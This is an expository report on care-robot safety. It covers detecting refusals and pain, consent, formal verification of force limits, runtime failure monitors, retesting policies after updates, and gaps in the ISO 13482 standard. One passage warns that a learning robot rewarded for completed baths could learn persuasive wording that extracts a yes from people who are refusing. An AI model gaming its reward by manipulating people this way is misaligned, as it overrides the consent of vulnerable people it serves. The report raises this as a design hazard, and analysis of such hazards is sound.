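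Two researchers independently rated the first part of every recording. Their agreement on how long each behaviour lasted averaged 0.905 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Their agreement on intensity was 0.728. People with a good checklist can therefore recognise refusals fairly consistently, which gives engineers a standard to test a robot against. But Backhouse and colleagues didn't film any baths, where the person is undressed and may object more.

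### Reading the face

Research on facial expressions has mostly been about detecting pain. The review *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* describes a network that distinguished people in no pain from people feeling the strongest heat used in an experiment. It was right 73.2% of the time on people who weren't in its training data. Another network, which graded pain into several levels, scored 90% on its own test images.

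A network with 73.2% accuracy would be hard to use during a bath. Suppose it checks the person's face once a minute for 20 minutes, the person is in pain for two of those minutes, and the network is equally accurate with and without pain. On average it would raise about 1.5 correct alarms and 4.8 false ones, so roughly three in four would be false. Mild pain would be harder to detect than the strong pain in the experiment.

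Such a system works least well for the people most likely to need it. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* reports that software for locating facial features performed significantly worse on older people with dementia than on older people living independently. *Efficacy of Neurorehabilitation Approaches in Traumatic Brain Injury Patients* describes research in which the humanoid robot Pepper recognised only 42% of neutral expressions on the faces of people with brain injuries. A model trained for such patients recognised 88%, so better training data can help a lot.

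*Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* compared the commercial program FaceReader with human coders and concluded that the program still needs a human observer. PainChek, a pain assessment tool for people with dementia, already combines software with a human observer. The software analyses the face while a carer fills in a checklist of other behaviours (*Faces of Pain in Dementia*).

Even perfect pain detection would not reveal whether someone consents. The woman who says "not there" may feel no pain, and a person having a shoulder stretched may grimace but want to continue. Signs of stress don't reliably reveal consent either. Leven and colleagues found slightly raised stress levels during the walks with the robot, although participants generally accepted its touch. Some of the rise in heart rate may have come from walking, because they had recorded the baseline while people filled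 in questionnaires.

### Should a robot guess?

The best reason to try to detect refusal from a person's behaviour is that some people have no other reliable way to object. Human carers miss refusals too. Backhouse and colleagues saw carers struggle to interpret what a person was communicating, and sometimes continue while the person put up with uncomfortable care. A detector that caught half of the refusals a busy carer missed would be useful even if it made many mistakes.

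But those mistakes would affect some people more than others. A person with spasticity may stiffen whenever someone lifts their arm, and if the robot treats this as refusal, they may never get a full wash because of their disability, which is also a harm. If the person can speak, they should be able to turn off or adjust any automatic detector. If they can't, a carer who knows them could help set it up by pointing out which movements usually mean "no".

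Privacy is harder to protect. Some people in *A robotic shower system* liked the idea because no carer would have to see them naked. They might like it less if a camera monitored their face and body throughout. Touch sensors would collect less sensitive data, and a camera system could at least process images on the robot and delete them immediately.

A robot's guess about whether someone consents should only be able to pause or end contact, never start or extend it. If the robot pauses by mistake, the person can tell it to continue. But if the robot can also treat its guess as permission, a relaxed face could override a spoken "no". Designers also have to avoid treating the absence of an alarm as consent, because a detector that misses half of all refusals will often raise no alarm when someone is trying to refuse.

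### Who may override a refusal?

Sometimes a robot can't let go immediately without hurting the person. If a patient says "stop" while a robot has her half rolled over, it has to keep touching her until she is lying securely. This is close to presumed consent, since she would almost certainly not want to be dropped. But this consent covers only the safest way of ending the contact, so the robot may not finish washing her back first. Before lifting her, the robot should tell her how long it will take to put her down, for example ten seconds, so that she can decide whether to accept the delay.

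A different dispute arises when refusing care would cause harm later. A woman with dementia may refuse to be washed although her skin is soiled with urine, which can cause burns and infections. Nordgren lists ways to respond, ranging from better explanations to rewards, deception and coercion. He thinks pressure can be justified for essential care such as washing when the care can't wait, there is no alternative, and professionals and close family agree that it is in her interest. He thinks coercion might be defensible, but only as a last resort in the most advanced dementia.

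He is stricter about robots, and concludes that carers should not deceive or coerce anyone into accepting one. Refusing a robot isn't the same as refusing a bath, because a person could do the washing instead. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* similarly argues that someone may reasonably refuse to be lifted by a robot, even one that is safer than a carer, if they value the human contact of being lifted.

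This argument is weaker if no carer is available. Leven and colleagues cite a forecast that Germany will be short of 352,000 carers by 2034, and such shortages are a main reason for building these robots. A person who refuses the robot may then go unwashed. Home nurses already accept this sometimes. In *Autonomy conquers all*, a nurse describes a woman with dementia who didn't shower for months before she let the nurses help.

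People also disagree about whether a robot should try to persuade someone who refuses. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked care-home residents, relatives and others about a robot that invites residents to therapy. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". Every group except the residents stressed that the robot should try to motivate a resident before accepting a refusal.

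*Clean, Pleasant, Governed* (Morris, McCloskey and colleagues, 2026) criticises this way of thinking in *Bathing Without a Battle*, a training video that its makers sent to more than 15,000 American nursing homes. The paper argues that the video treats cleanliness as non-negotiable and refusals as problems to overcome. In a trial with 240 residents, the video's gentler methods reduced agitation and aggression, which is a real benefit. This suggests that many people object more to how carers wash them than to being washed, but a resident who has stopped struggling hasn't necessarily agreed to be washed.

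The criticism applies more strongly to a learning robot. If it receives a reward for each completed bath, it could learn which wording most often produces a yes. Nordgren's list includes "You have always liked to do this, haven't you?" A carer can notice when this question confuses or upsets someone, but a reward based only on finished baths would not penalise a policy for asking it. Designers should therefore fix the wording in advance and keep completed baths out of the reward.

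A robot should never force a wash on someone who is resisting. The force limits in earlier sections don't make it safe to restrain a struggling person, and the robot can't judge whether the wash is urgent enough to justify restraint. Morris and colleagues also note that Australian rules allow restrictive measures only as a last resort, in the least restrictive form and for the shortest possible time. Having a familiar carer try again an hour later would usually be less restrictive than having a machine hold the person down. If the staff and family decide that the person must be washed despite refusing, a human should do it and be able to justify the decision afterwards.

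## How can anyone show that a stop condition works?

Suppose a bathing robot follows the rule "If the person pulls her arm away, let go and back off." Before anyone relies on this rule, someone has to show that the robot detects the pull, that it lets go soon enough, that letting go doesn't hurt her, and that the rule is the right one. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. A robot could detect every pull but take two seconds to open its gripper, or open it instantly and drop a weak arm onto the bed rail.

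| Claim | Suitable evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger fires | Trials or recordings of people pulling away, including people with spasms or weak arms | Healthy volunteers pull harder and more clearly than a patient would |
| It fires in time | Timing from the start of the pull until the gripper is open | The test times the software but leaves out the sensors and motors |
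| The response is safe on a real body | Force measurements, dummies, then cautious trials with people | The dummy has no painful shoulder |
| The rule is the right one | Interviews, long trials with users, records of complaints and injuries | People who dislike the robot drop out of the trial |

Verification means checking that a robot follows its rule. Validation means checking that the rule suits the people it is meant for, which no laboratory measurement can establish. If the rule requires the robot to let go at a pull of 10 newtons and it always does, it passes verification even if the person pulling can manage only 5 newtons.

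### Computing everything that could happen

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a limit holds in every case a model allows, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tried. In reachability analysis, a common method, engineers describe each uncertain quantity as a range, compute every state that the robot and the person could reach, and check that none breaks the limit.

A feeding fork might approach at up to 0.12 metres per second, start braking 0.1 seconds after a stop order and slow at 1 metre per second squared. It would then need at most 0.22 seconds and 1.9 cm to stop. If the person's head can move towards the fork at up to 0.3 metres per second, it could cover 6.6 cm in that time. The camera's error adds another 0.5 cm. If the fork is more than 9 cm away when the stop order comes, it will therefore stop before it meets the head, for any speeds and errors within those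 ranges. At shorter distances, the proof has to show that any contact would be gentle, because the food has to reach the mouth.

Liu and Althoff, in *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, worked out such a proof for a robot arm and a human hand at the Technical University of Munich. They count the system as safe at any moment if the robot is standing still, if it can't be touching the person, or if the force of any collision would stay within their limits of 220 newtons for a brief impact and 140 newtons for lasting pressure.

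The model used to predict the collision force represents the hand as a mass behind a spring and a damper. The robot arm's compliant controller makes the arm behave like a mass, spring and damper too, so the collision equations are simple enough to solve while the robot is moving. The model has one version for a hand that can move away and another for a hand trapped against something solid.

The researchers built the models from real collisions, 43 between the robot and a free hand and 41 in which the robot pressed a hand against a table. For safety, they trapped only Liu's hand. Software then searched for the narrowest range of predicted forces that contained every measurement. The range for a free hand includes an allowance of about 80 newtons either way for model error, which is a large share of a 220-newton limit.

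Before each short movement, the computer plans how to stop the arm. It checks that plan against every moment when a collision could occur and every hand speed up to a set maximum, such as 2 metres per second. If the plan passes, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise, the arm follows the last plan that passed, so it always has a checked way to stop.

Liu and Althoff had the arm repeat a movement while the hand first stayed clear, then entered the arm's path, then struck the arm. With cameras tracking the hand, the arm ran at full speed less than a metre from it and slowed when it got in the way. The measured force never exceeded the predicted maximum. Without tracking, the arm stayed slow throughout because its controller had to allow for a collision at any time.

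This is stronger evidence than a row of successful tests, but only for hands that behave like the ones in the model. The range was built to contain the recorded collisions, so they can't show whether it would also contain those of an 85-year-old. The proof also assumes that the contact is blunt and accidental and that the person stays passive afterwards. A bathing robot touches people on purpose, and they may pull away. Extending the method to another part of the body requires new collision experiments there, which may be impossible for the neck, where physicians have refused to allow even pain tests.

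A stationary robot also can't be counted as safe when it is holding someone up. The separate limit on lasting force covers clamping of the hand, but the model doesn't cover falls.

Contact makes proofs harder because the equations of motion change as a sponge hovers, lands, sticks and slides within a single stroke. Zhang and colleagues explain that a proof often stops being valid at these changes, so engineers may need a separate proof for each kind of contact. They then also have to show that switching from one kind of contact to another is safe.

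### Proving the filter instead of the policy

Proving anything about a large neural network directly is difficult. Engineers can instead prove that a safety filter blocks every dangerous command, whatever the network proposes. Filters based on control barrier functions rely on this idea.

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) puts this kind of filter, called SaRA shield, around policies that learn to hand over objects and do other shared tasks in simulation. A policy's action can last 0.2 seconds, too long for a single check, so the shield checks many times during each action. Each time, it adds a safe stop to the end of the next small movement and computes everywhere the robot and the person could be. If the check fails, the robot follows the last stop that passed, as in Liu and Althoff's method.

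For tasks without contact, the shield halts the arm before a possible collision. A handover requires contact, so another mode slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. The proof makes no assumption about the policy's output, so it still applies if the policy is untrained, badly trained or retrained every night.

But limiting the speed at contact doesn't limit how hard the robot presses afterwards. Suppose a stiff arm kept advancing at 5 millimetres per second into the back of someone lying on a table. With ISO's stiffness value for the back, 35 newtons per millimetre, the force would rise by 175 newtons every second and pass ISO's limit after 1.2 seconds. On a face held against a headrest, the force would pass the limit there in less than 0.2 seconds. Thumm and colleagues plan to add a compliant controller, which would help.

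The proof also assumes that the robot's information about the person is correct. In these experiments, the shield receives the position and velocity of each body part from the simulator. In a bedroom, a blanket may hide the arm that the robot is about to touch. The shield would then work as proved but use the wrong position for the arm.

A limit on speed or force doesn't cover consent either. Engineers could add the consent rule from the previous section, so that the filter blocks contact with any body part the software has marked as refused. They could then prove that the sponge never touches a marked part, but not that the software marks a part whenever the person objects, because marking depends on the software recognising what the person said or did.

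A proof of safety is also no proof of usefulness. A filter that never lets the robot move would pass every check described here.

### Measuring force on a stand-in for the body

Test laboratories measure the force of contact by running the robot into an instrument. In the instrument, a spring imitates the stiffness of the body region, a soft layer imitates flesh, a sensor records the force, and a pressure-sensitive film shows how the force is distributed. Technicians record both the peak force and the force that remains afterwards. ISO/PAS 5672, a 2023 specification, sets out such measurements for industrial robots that work near people.

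ISO (2020) published a separate guide for personal care robots, ISO/TR 23482-1. It includes tests of stopping distance, devices strapped to the body, and force control during both intended and accidental contact. An annex describes checking artificial skin for damage. The guide's chapter on the reliability of autonomous decisions lists only one specific test, for identifying objects.

The guide lets the manufacturer choose the tests and their settings based on a risk assessment of the robot. ISO acknowledged that the methods "have not been implemented or evaluated broadly". Too few laboratories could run them to allow a formal comparison, so two laboratories might have given the same robot different results.

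A learned policy is also harder to test because its movements aren't fixed. A hand-programmed arm follows a known path, so an inspector can find the few places where it might trap someone. A policy produces a new path for each person, and the contact force can change with the arm's posture even at the same speed. Testing ten body regions, five arm postures and four angles, three times each, takes 600 measurements, and the policy may still move the arm into an untested posture if the next person lies differently.

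If the low-level controller caps the robot's speed and stiffness whatever the policy commands, the laboratory can measure forces at those caps, using the heaviest tool and the worst posture it can find. A new path within the caps then needs no new force measurement, provided that the laboratory did find the worst case. These tests don't cover hazards that depend on the path itself, such as a sleeve catching on an elbow or a spine twisting during a roll.

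Dummies have weight and take up space in a real bed, but they don't react to anything. ISO recommends using them instead of people wherever possible, which is sensible when a test provokes falls and collisions. Simulated people can go through thousands of accidents, but they react only as programmed. Only human trials show how people actually react, and these trials have to stay gentle. The most dangerous reactions are therefore the least well recorded. Zhang and colleagues cite the scarcity of failures and near misses in contact data as one reason why safety lags in general-purpose robot policies.

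A reasonable order is to search for bad cases in simulation, reproduce the worst of them on an instrument or a dummy, and only then test on people, at forces well below those already measured. The human trials should include people with the conditions the robot is meant for, since their movements are the most likely to be missing from its training.

### How much a clean record proves

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time as a technical feat, but notes that if it made 10,000 movements a day, it would make 100 mistakes. A success rate per movement can therefore sound much better than it is.

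A clean record has a similar weakness. If each trial has the same chance *p* of failing and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that still fits a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. After 300 perfect movements, which the robot in that example would make in about 45 minutes, the failure rate could still be 1%.

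Trials on the same person are rarely independent. In the ContactRL study, the force stayed below 10 newtons in all 360 handovers. If the handovers were independent, up to 0.8% of future handovers could still exceed that force. But only 12 people took part, and if the force depends mainly on how a person holds their hand, the effective sample size is 12. The robot could then exceed 10 newtons with up to 22% of people.

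Suppose a massage company reports 10,000 half-hour sessions, or 5,000 hours, without an injury. The injury rate could still be 3 in 5,000 hours. The table compares that rate with the failure rates that define the performance levels. The third column shows how long a function would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate each level by experience alone.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Clean hours needed | Half-hour sessions |
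|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 60,000,000 |

The company's 10,000 sessions would not be enough to show even level a. Engineers grade a stop circuit by calculation rather than by running it for three million hours. They work out its failure rate from how often the components fail, whether a second channel can take over and how much of the circuit checks itself.

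That calculation covers dangerous failures of the safety function, such as a switch contact that welds shut so that the stop button no longer works. It leaves out a classifier that labels a flinch as a shiver, because no part has broken. A robot with a level d stop circuit may still keep washing someone who is trying to get away, because nothing has triggered the circuit. The circuit's grade therefore doesn't cover the policy's judgement. Holding the policy's mistakes to the same number makes sense only after deciding which mistakes count as dangerous.

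Most of those 10,000 sessions may also not have tested the stop. If customers needed it in 200 of them and it worked every time, only those 200 are evidence that it works, and it could still fail up to 1.5% of the time. That figure also assumes the company knows about every time a customer wanted to stop, but its records would show no problem if someone put up with the pressure until the end.

### Monitors for unfamiliar situations

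Since no test can include every situation, a robot can carry a runtime monitor that checks for signs of trouble during use, such as PRISM, the stoppability monitor for humanoids. Most recent work is on robots that handle objects using vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that needs only a description of the task and recordings of successful runs. One part checks whether the policy's successive plans agree, because a policy that keeps changing its plan may be about to collide with something. The other part uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress.

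A monitor usually produces a risk score, and engineers choose the score at which it raises an alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets this threshold using successful runs that the monitor wasn't trained on. The threshold changes during the task, since a score that is normal while the robot is grasping may be a bad sign while it is moving through empty space. If engineers choose a false-alarm rate of 10%, about one successful run in ten should trigger the alarm, as long as later runs resemble those used to set the threshold.

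Stop conditions often don't work. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested an existing monitor on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects, different lighting and new tasks. With one policy, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.41. Setting off the alarm in every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed. The researchers then trained the monitor and set its threshold using deliberately altered scenes and instructions. Its score rose to 0.54, still worse than setting off the alarm every time. With another policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for setting off the alarm every time.

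These scores are averages over nine alarm thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold could do better. But changing a lamp or duvet is ordinary in a bedroom, and a care robot's monitor would have to work reliably after either change.

Detection speed is easy to overstate too. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines detection time as an average over the failures the monitor catches. A monitor that catches only obvious failures can look fast because the ones it misses don't count toward the average.

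Even an early, correct alarm may be useless. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robots at many points during a task, then restarted them more than 128,000 times with different responses. Only 14 of one policy's 66 failures included a point from which carrying on had a reasonable chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it froze, let go of any object it held and backed off. In other conditions, the same script made recovery less likely. The trigger and the response therefore need to be tested together.

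The researchers also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if each alarm makes it start the task again. In simplified form, the break-even rate is

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{S}{E}$$

where *p* is the share of runs that would fail, *S* is what the monitor saves on average per failing run, and *E* is the extra cost of a needless stop. If one run in seven fails and a needless stop costs five times as much as an early alarm saves, the break-even rate is about 3%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found limits of 2.0 to 3.3%, even for an ideal detector that recognises every failure immediately. Conventional scores favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 comparisons by cost showed that using them was better than never stopping.

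Their figures are based on time and resets in a simulator, so they don't carry over to care. If an early alarm keeps a robot from pushing food at someone who is coughing, *S* includes the harm avoided. If *S* were twice as large as *E* and the failure rate stayed the same, false alarms in up to a third of good runs would be acceptable. Fewer would be acceptable if the stop itself could hurt someone, as it can when a robot is holding a patient.

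The cues would need to change as well. One monitor in the study counts how long the robot's hand has gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks, so a feeding arm that waits 30 seconds while someone chews would look stuck. More seriously, these monitors learn what is normal from runs that completed the task, which could include baths the person was trying to refuse. Somebody who recognises refusals would have to label the recordings first.

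### Retesting after an update

Some earlier test results may still apply after an update, and keeping the parts of the system separate enough helps testers tell which ones.

| What changes | What can still stand | What needs testing again |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, under an unchanged filter | The proof for the filter, and force measurements made at its limits | The policy's own stops, and any monitor that reads its internal signals |
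| The network that detects refusals | The force measurements | Every recorded refusal, and the delay before the robot stops |
| The tool or a force limit | The recordings used to test the triggers | Contact measurements, and any proof that used the old values |
| The person's health | The reliability of the stop circuit | The force limits and triggers for that person |

In the first row's case, an update meant to improve the robot could disable its monitor without anyone noticing. The monitor that Rajaprakash and colleagues improved uses signals inside the policy's network, and they kept the policy fixed throughout. After retraining, the same signals may mean something else.

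A company can easily test a new trigger on recordings of earlier stops. Suppose it has 200 recorded refusals, of which the old network detected 180 and the new one detects 184. The new network may have picked up ten that the old one missed, while missing six that the old one detected. The company should look at each of those six before releasing the update, since one of them may be the only way a particular user can object.

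Recordings are less useful for testing the robot's response. If the new policy approaches from another direction, the person would have reacted differently than in the recording. Rajaprakash and colleagues ran their policy again whenever they changed the scene or instruction, because its movements could change too. For a care robot, that means running new tests with a simulated person or a dummy, and eventually with people.

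Under the 3/*n* rule, a company needs about 300 stops without a miss to show that a new version misses fewer than 1% of wanted stops. With weekly updates, it would need 300 new ones every week. A controller that learns after every session changes too often to build up that record. The practical solution is to freeze whatever detects and carries out the stop, and let the robot learn only within limits already tested.

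### A dispute over test results

The public rarely learns what a company's tests found. A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, gives one side's account. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed the suit in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

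According to *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a blog post about the complaint, Gruendel alleges that the Figure 02 robot produced a force more than 20 times the human pain threshold in impact tests, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash 0.64 cm deep into a steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee, and that the company dropped work on certifying the emergency stop. A spokesperson for Figure said he was "terminated for poor performance" and called his allegations falsehoods that the company would discredit in court. Gruendel says he had received a raise and a positive review weeks earlier, and that the company attributed his firing to a change in business direction.

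Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Figure's founder dated 6 December, notes that none of the claims has been tested at trial. The reported force, 20 times the pain threshold, is also hard to interpret without knowing which body region the test represented, how fast the robot was moving and what measured the force. The result would mean something different for a fast swing of the arm than for the robot's intended speed near people.

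In September 2026, Figure said that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in 30 homes where they hadn't trained. According to Modern Robotics, nobody independent has tested Figure's home demonstrations. The 56% measures finished chores, so it doesn't show how often somebody needed to stop a robot, or how quickly the robot stopped when they tried.

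## What does ISO 13482 require, and what does it leave out for learned controllers?

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that assist people outside industry and medicine. ISO published it in February 2014, before researchers had built most of the learned controllers described above. A company that sells a feeding arm or a care humanoid today has to apply its general hazard rules to a neural network, which the committee probably didn't have in mind.

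ISO sells the 79-page standard for 204 Swiss francs. A free preview contains the table of contents, the scope, the definitions and the start of the clause on risk assessment.

### Which robots it covers

ISO names three main types of personal care robot. A mobile servant robot travels to do tasks such as handling objects, a physical assistant robot, such as an exoskeleton, supplements a person's abilities, and a person carrier robot transports people. The standard excludes toys, industrial and military robots, robots that fly or travel on water, and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. It also excludes medical devices, and this exclusion matters most for robots that touch people.

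Because of that exclusion, a robot's purpose can matter more than its mechanics. An exoskeleton that helps healthy people climb stairs falls under ISO 13482, but the same exoskeleton sold for retraining people to walk after a stroke is normally a medical device. ReWalk, EksoNR and Atalante X are therefore outside the standard. A massage robot could be covered or excluded, depending on whether the company sells it for relaxation or for treating back pain. ISO notes that the standard's principles can be useful for excluded robots, but their makers don't have to follow them.

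A massage arm also fits none of the three types well, because it doesn't travel, carry anyone or help the customer do something. It still meets the general definition of a personal care robot, which is a non-medical service robot that directly improves people's quality of life.

### From hazards to safeguards

ISO 13482 is a type-C standard, meaning it applies to one kind of machine. Type-A standards contain principles for all machinery, and type-B standards cover one aspect of safety, such as emergency stops. A type-C standard takes precedence where it deviates from the other two types.

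The manufacturer has to look for hazards in each new design, estimate the risk from each and reduce it. ISO describes three ways to reduce risk. On a massage robot, rounded tips and motors too weak to break a rib would be inherently safe design. A force limit and a stop button would be protective measures. A warning to customers with blood clots would be information for use. Once the design and the protective measures are in place, the manufacturer must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. What counts as acceptable depends on the application and the intended use.

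A force penalty in a policy's training is hard to classify in this scheme because it is part of the design but, unlike a weak motor, doesn't rule out hard pushes. A safety filter is easier to classify, as a protective measure.

ISO's *Robotics* (ISO/TR 23482-2, 2019) gives guidance on applying ISO 13482. According to BSI, the British standards body, it clarifies the terms and requirements that standard introduced for close contact between people and robots, and offers extra help to designers with little experience of risk assessment. It includes examples and covers all service robots, but as a technical report it adds no binding requirements.

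### Decisions, stopping and force

ISO 13482 requires manufacturers, when they identify hazards, to give particular consideration to the uncertainty of a robot's autonomous decisions and to what could happen if one is wrong. They must also consider users' different physical conditions and people who move unexpectedly. A separate clause of about a page covers "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) includes this among the standard's safety hazards and notes that ISO doesn't list ethical hazards.

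A classifier that mistakes a spasm for a bite and so leaves the fork in someone's mouth has clearly made an incorrect decision in this sense. It is less clear whether a robot has made one if it mistakes a refusal for a shiver and gently washes someone who doesn't want to be washed. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and ISO 12100, the type-A standard behind the risk assessment, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. An unwanted wash that causes neither may therefore not count as a risk.

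ISO 13482's clause on stopping takes up about three pages, while its clauses on force control and "Verification and validation" each take up less than one. Page counts are only a rough guide, since a short clause can refer to longer rules elsewhere. For example, one of the standard's binding references is IEC 60204-1, which requires an emergency stop to end with the power off. But ISO 13482 takes precedence because it is a type-C standard, so ISO could write a different rule for robots that hold patients even if IEC 60204-1 stays the same.

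Some of the definitions suit a robot that moves around people better than one that touches them. A "protective stop space" is a zone in which the robot stops if a person enters. A bathing robot could not work with such a zone around its sponge, because the person being washed would always be inside it. ISO's broader term "safeguarded space" works better, because the robot may respond to a person there by slowing down or limiting its force.

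ISO defines a force limit as the greatest force that a point on the robot can exert without creating an unacceptable risk. The definition gives no number, so the manufacturer has to determine the limit.

### The revision

Work on a second edition began in November 2021, according to DIN's *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body. National standards bodies voted on a draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), between August and November 2024. The draft covers "service robots", including those used at work, and explicitly includes stationary ones, so a massage arm bolted to a table would fit the standard's scope more easily than it does now. It still excludes medical devices.

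The committee reorganised the document by robot type and added clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. The clause on wearable robots is about ten pages long and has headings for loss of power, assistive forces, joint injuries from movement beyond the wearer's range, and uncoordinated motion. These hazards match the main dangers of learned exoskeleton control quite closely. For example, uncoordinated motion would include a mistimed push at the hip.

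The draft also defines a "low-power wearable robot" as one that its user can overpower. The distinction is useful, but whether a robot counts as low-power depends on who wears it. A hip exoskeleton that a healthy 30-year-old can easily resist may be too strong for a frail 85-year-old.

A new annex of about 17 pages sets performance requirements for safety functions. It is normative, so manufacturers must follow it to comply, whereas every annex in the 2014 edition is only informative. The draft's clause on control systems has headings for determining how severe an injury could be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. Someone with quadriplegia can't duck away from a fork, so an honest assessment should lead to a stricter reliability requirement for the stop than it would for someone who can. But like the existing performance levels, these requirements apply to the stop itself,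 not to the policy's decisions.

The committee removed the clauses on person carriers, which could make the standard less useful for care humanoids. The draft explicitly excludes requirements for transporting people, but it still applies to a robot with several uses if one of them is within its scope. A humanoid that fetches drinks and also carries patients from bed to wheelchair would be covered, but the standard might contain nothing specific about the carrying, the more dangerous task. Whether a two-metre transfer counts as transport is open to interpretation.

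ISO registered the final draft in July 2025 and still listed it as under development and awaiting formal approval in June 2026. *ARC*, *Physical AI* and *ARC-2*, all published in autumn 2026, still cite the 2014 edition, so it was probably still current in December 2026. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* dates an update to 2025, but only the final draft is from that year. The final draft may differ from the 2024 draft in places.

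The revision has taken at least four and a half years, while a company can retrain a policy overnight. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology. ISO has started another standard for requirements shared by service and industrial robots. It was still a working draft in April 2026.

### Missing numbers

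In 2014, ISO acknowledged in the scope of ISO 13482 that there was no "exhaustive and internationally recognized data" on pain or injury from impacts. It suggested that future editions might include more complete figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

The 2024 draft drops that suggestion from its introduction, and none of its annexes has a title about pain or injury limits. ISO has since put force limits for factory workers into ISO 10218-2, as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes, but the draft's list of binding references doesn't include that standard. Any figures for contact would have to come from the draft's own clauses or from the manufacturer.

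The 2014 edition requires a manufacturer who takes numbers from another source to validate that they are appropriate, and a footnote on some of the referenced standards specifically mentions elderly people and children. The maker of a bathing robot therefore can't simply copy the factory table. But the maker may be unable to meet the validation requirement, because nobody has established force limits for frail people.

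### Who allows the contact, and who can stop it?

ISO 13482 defines "allowed contact" as any touching that the manufacturer permits, and the 2024 draft keeps this almost word for word. The definition doesn't mention the person being touched. If a manufacturer permits its robot to wipe people's stomachs, the wipe is still an allowed contact after a woman being bathed has said "not there". It also doesn't count as an "unintended contact", because the standard uses that term for touching that the robot didn't plan.

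An assessor needs this definition to know which contacts the designer planned for and to judge the rest as collisions. A manufacturer can choose to allow only contact that the person has agreed to, but the definition doesn't require this. A robot could therefore ignore every refusal and still make only allowed contacts.

ISO's definition of the operator as the person designated to change the robot's settings and program, and to start, monitor and stop it, raises a similar problem. A user is either the operator or the person who benefits from the robot's service, and one person can be both. When a daughter controls a bathing robot from a tablet while it washes her mother, the daughter is the operator and the mother is a user. The definitions allow the mother her own control, since a "command device" can be for the operator or a user, but they don't settle whether she must have one or whether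 it must suit a person who can't move her hands.

The definition also fits updates badly because it assumes that a designated person makes program changes. If a policy retrains itself overnight on data from the day's baths, its behaviour changes without anyone in that role deciding to change it.

### What about training data and updates?

The table compares several problems of learned control with the nearest provisions in the standard. "Text" means ISO's published wording shows the gap. "Inferred" means the gap follows from how that wording would apply to a learned controller.

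| Problem | Nearest provision | What remains open | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Manufacturers must consider wrong autonomous decisions | No heading in either edition, and no 2014 definition, refers to training data | Text |
| Unfamiliar bodies | Manufacturers must consider users' different physical conditions | How many people, and with which conditions, the policy should have met in training or testing | Inferred |
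| Updates | Manufacturers must look for hazards in each design | Whether a retrained policy counts as a new design | Inferred |
| Withdrawn consent | The standard covers stopping and manual controls | No heading in either edition, and no 2014 definition, refers to consent or refusal | Text |

The absence of a heading suggests that the committee had no requirement on the subject large enough to need one, though a clause could still touch on it. The 2014 bibliography supports this. *Роботы и робототехнические устройства* (2016), the Russian edition of the standard, lists 59 sources, including robot crash tests and a study of head injuries in primates and human skulls, but none about machine learning. The 2024 draft's binding references don't include a standard on machine learning either, although ISO lists its artificial intelligence committee among those in liaison with its robotics committee.

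Manufacturers of physical assistant robots and person carriers must specifically consider how well the robot fits human anatomy and its variability. That item on ISO's list doesn't mention mobile servant robots, the type closest to a care humanoid, perhaps because in 2014 servant robots were expected to hand objects to people, not to lift people.

The most practical difficulty is deciding when an updated policy counts as a new design. If every update does, a company that releases a new policy each week would have to do 52 hazard analyses a year, many of them repeating the previous one. If updates never count, the company could legally sell the robot with an analysis of a policy that no longer runs on it. A sensible reading would require a new analysis whenever an update could affect a hazard. Someone would then have to decide which updates those are, and a company in a hurry has an incentive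 to decide that hardly any qualify.

*Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to improve people's wellbeing, found that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 doesn't appear to address psychological or emotional harm. The 2024 draft has a heading for mental stress, so it may partly fill this gap. Fear of a robot that keeps coming back after a refusal could count as mental stress, which would give assessors one way to consider consent within a standard about harm.

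### Lee's criticism

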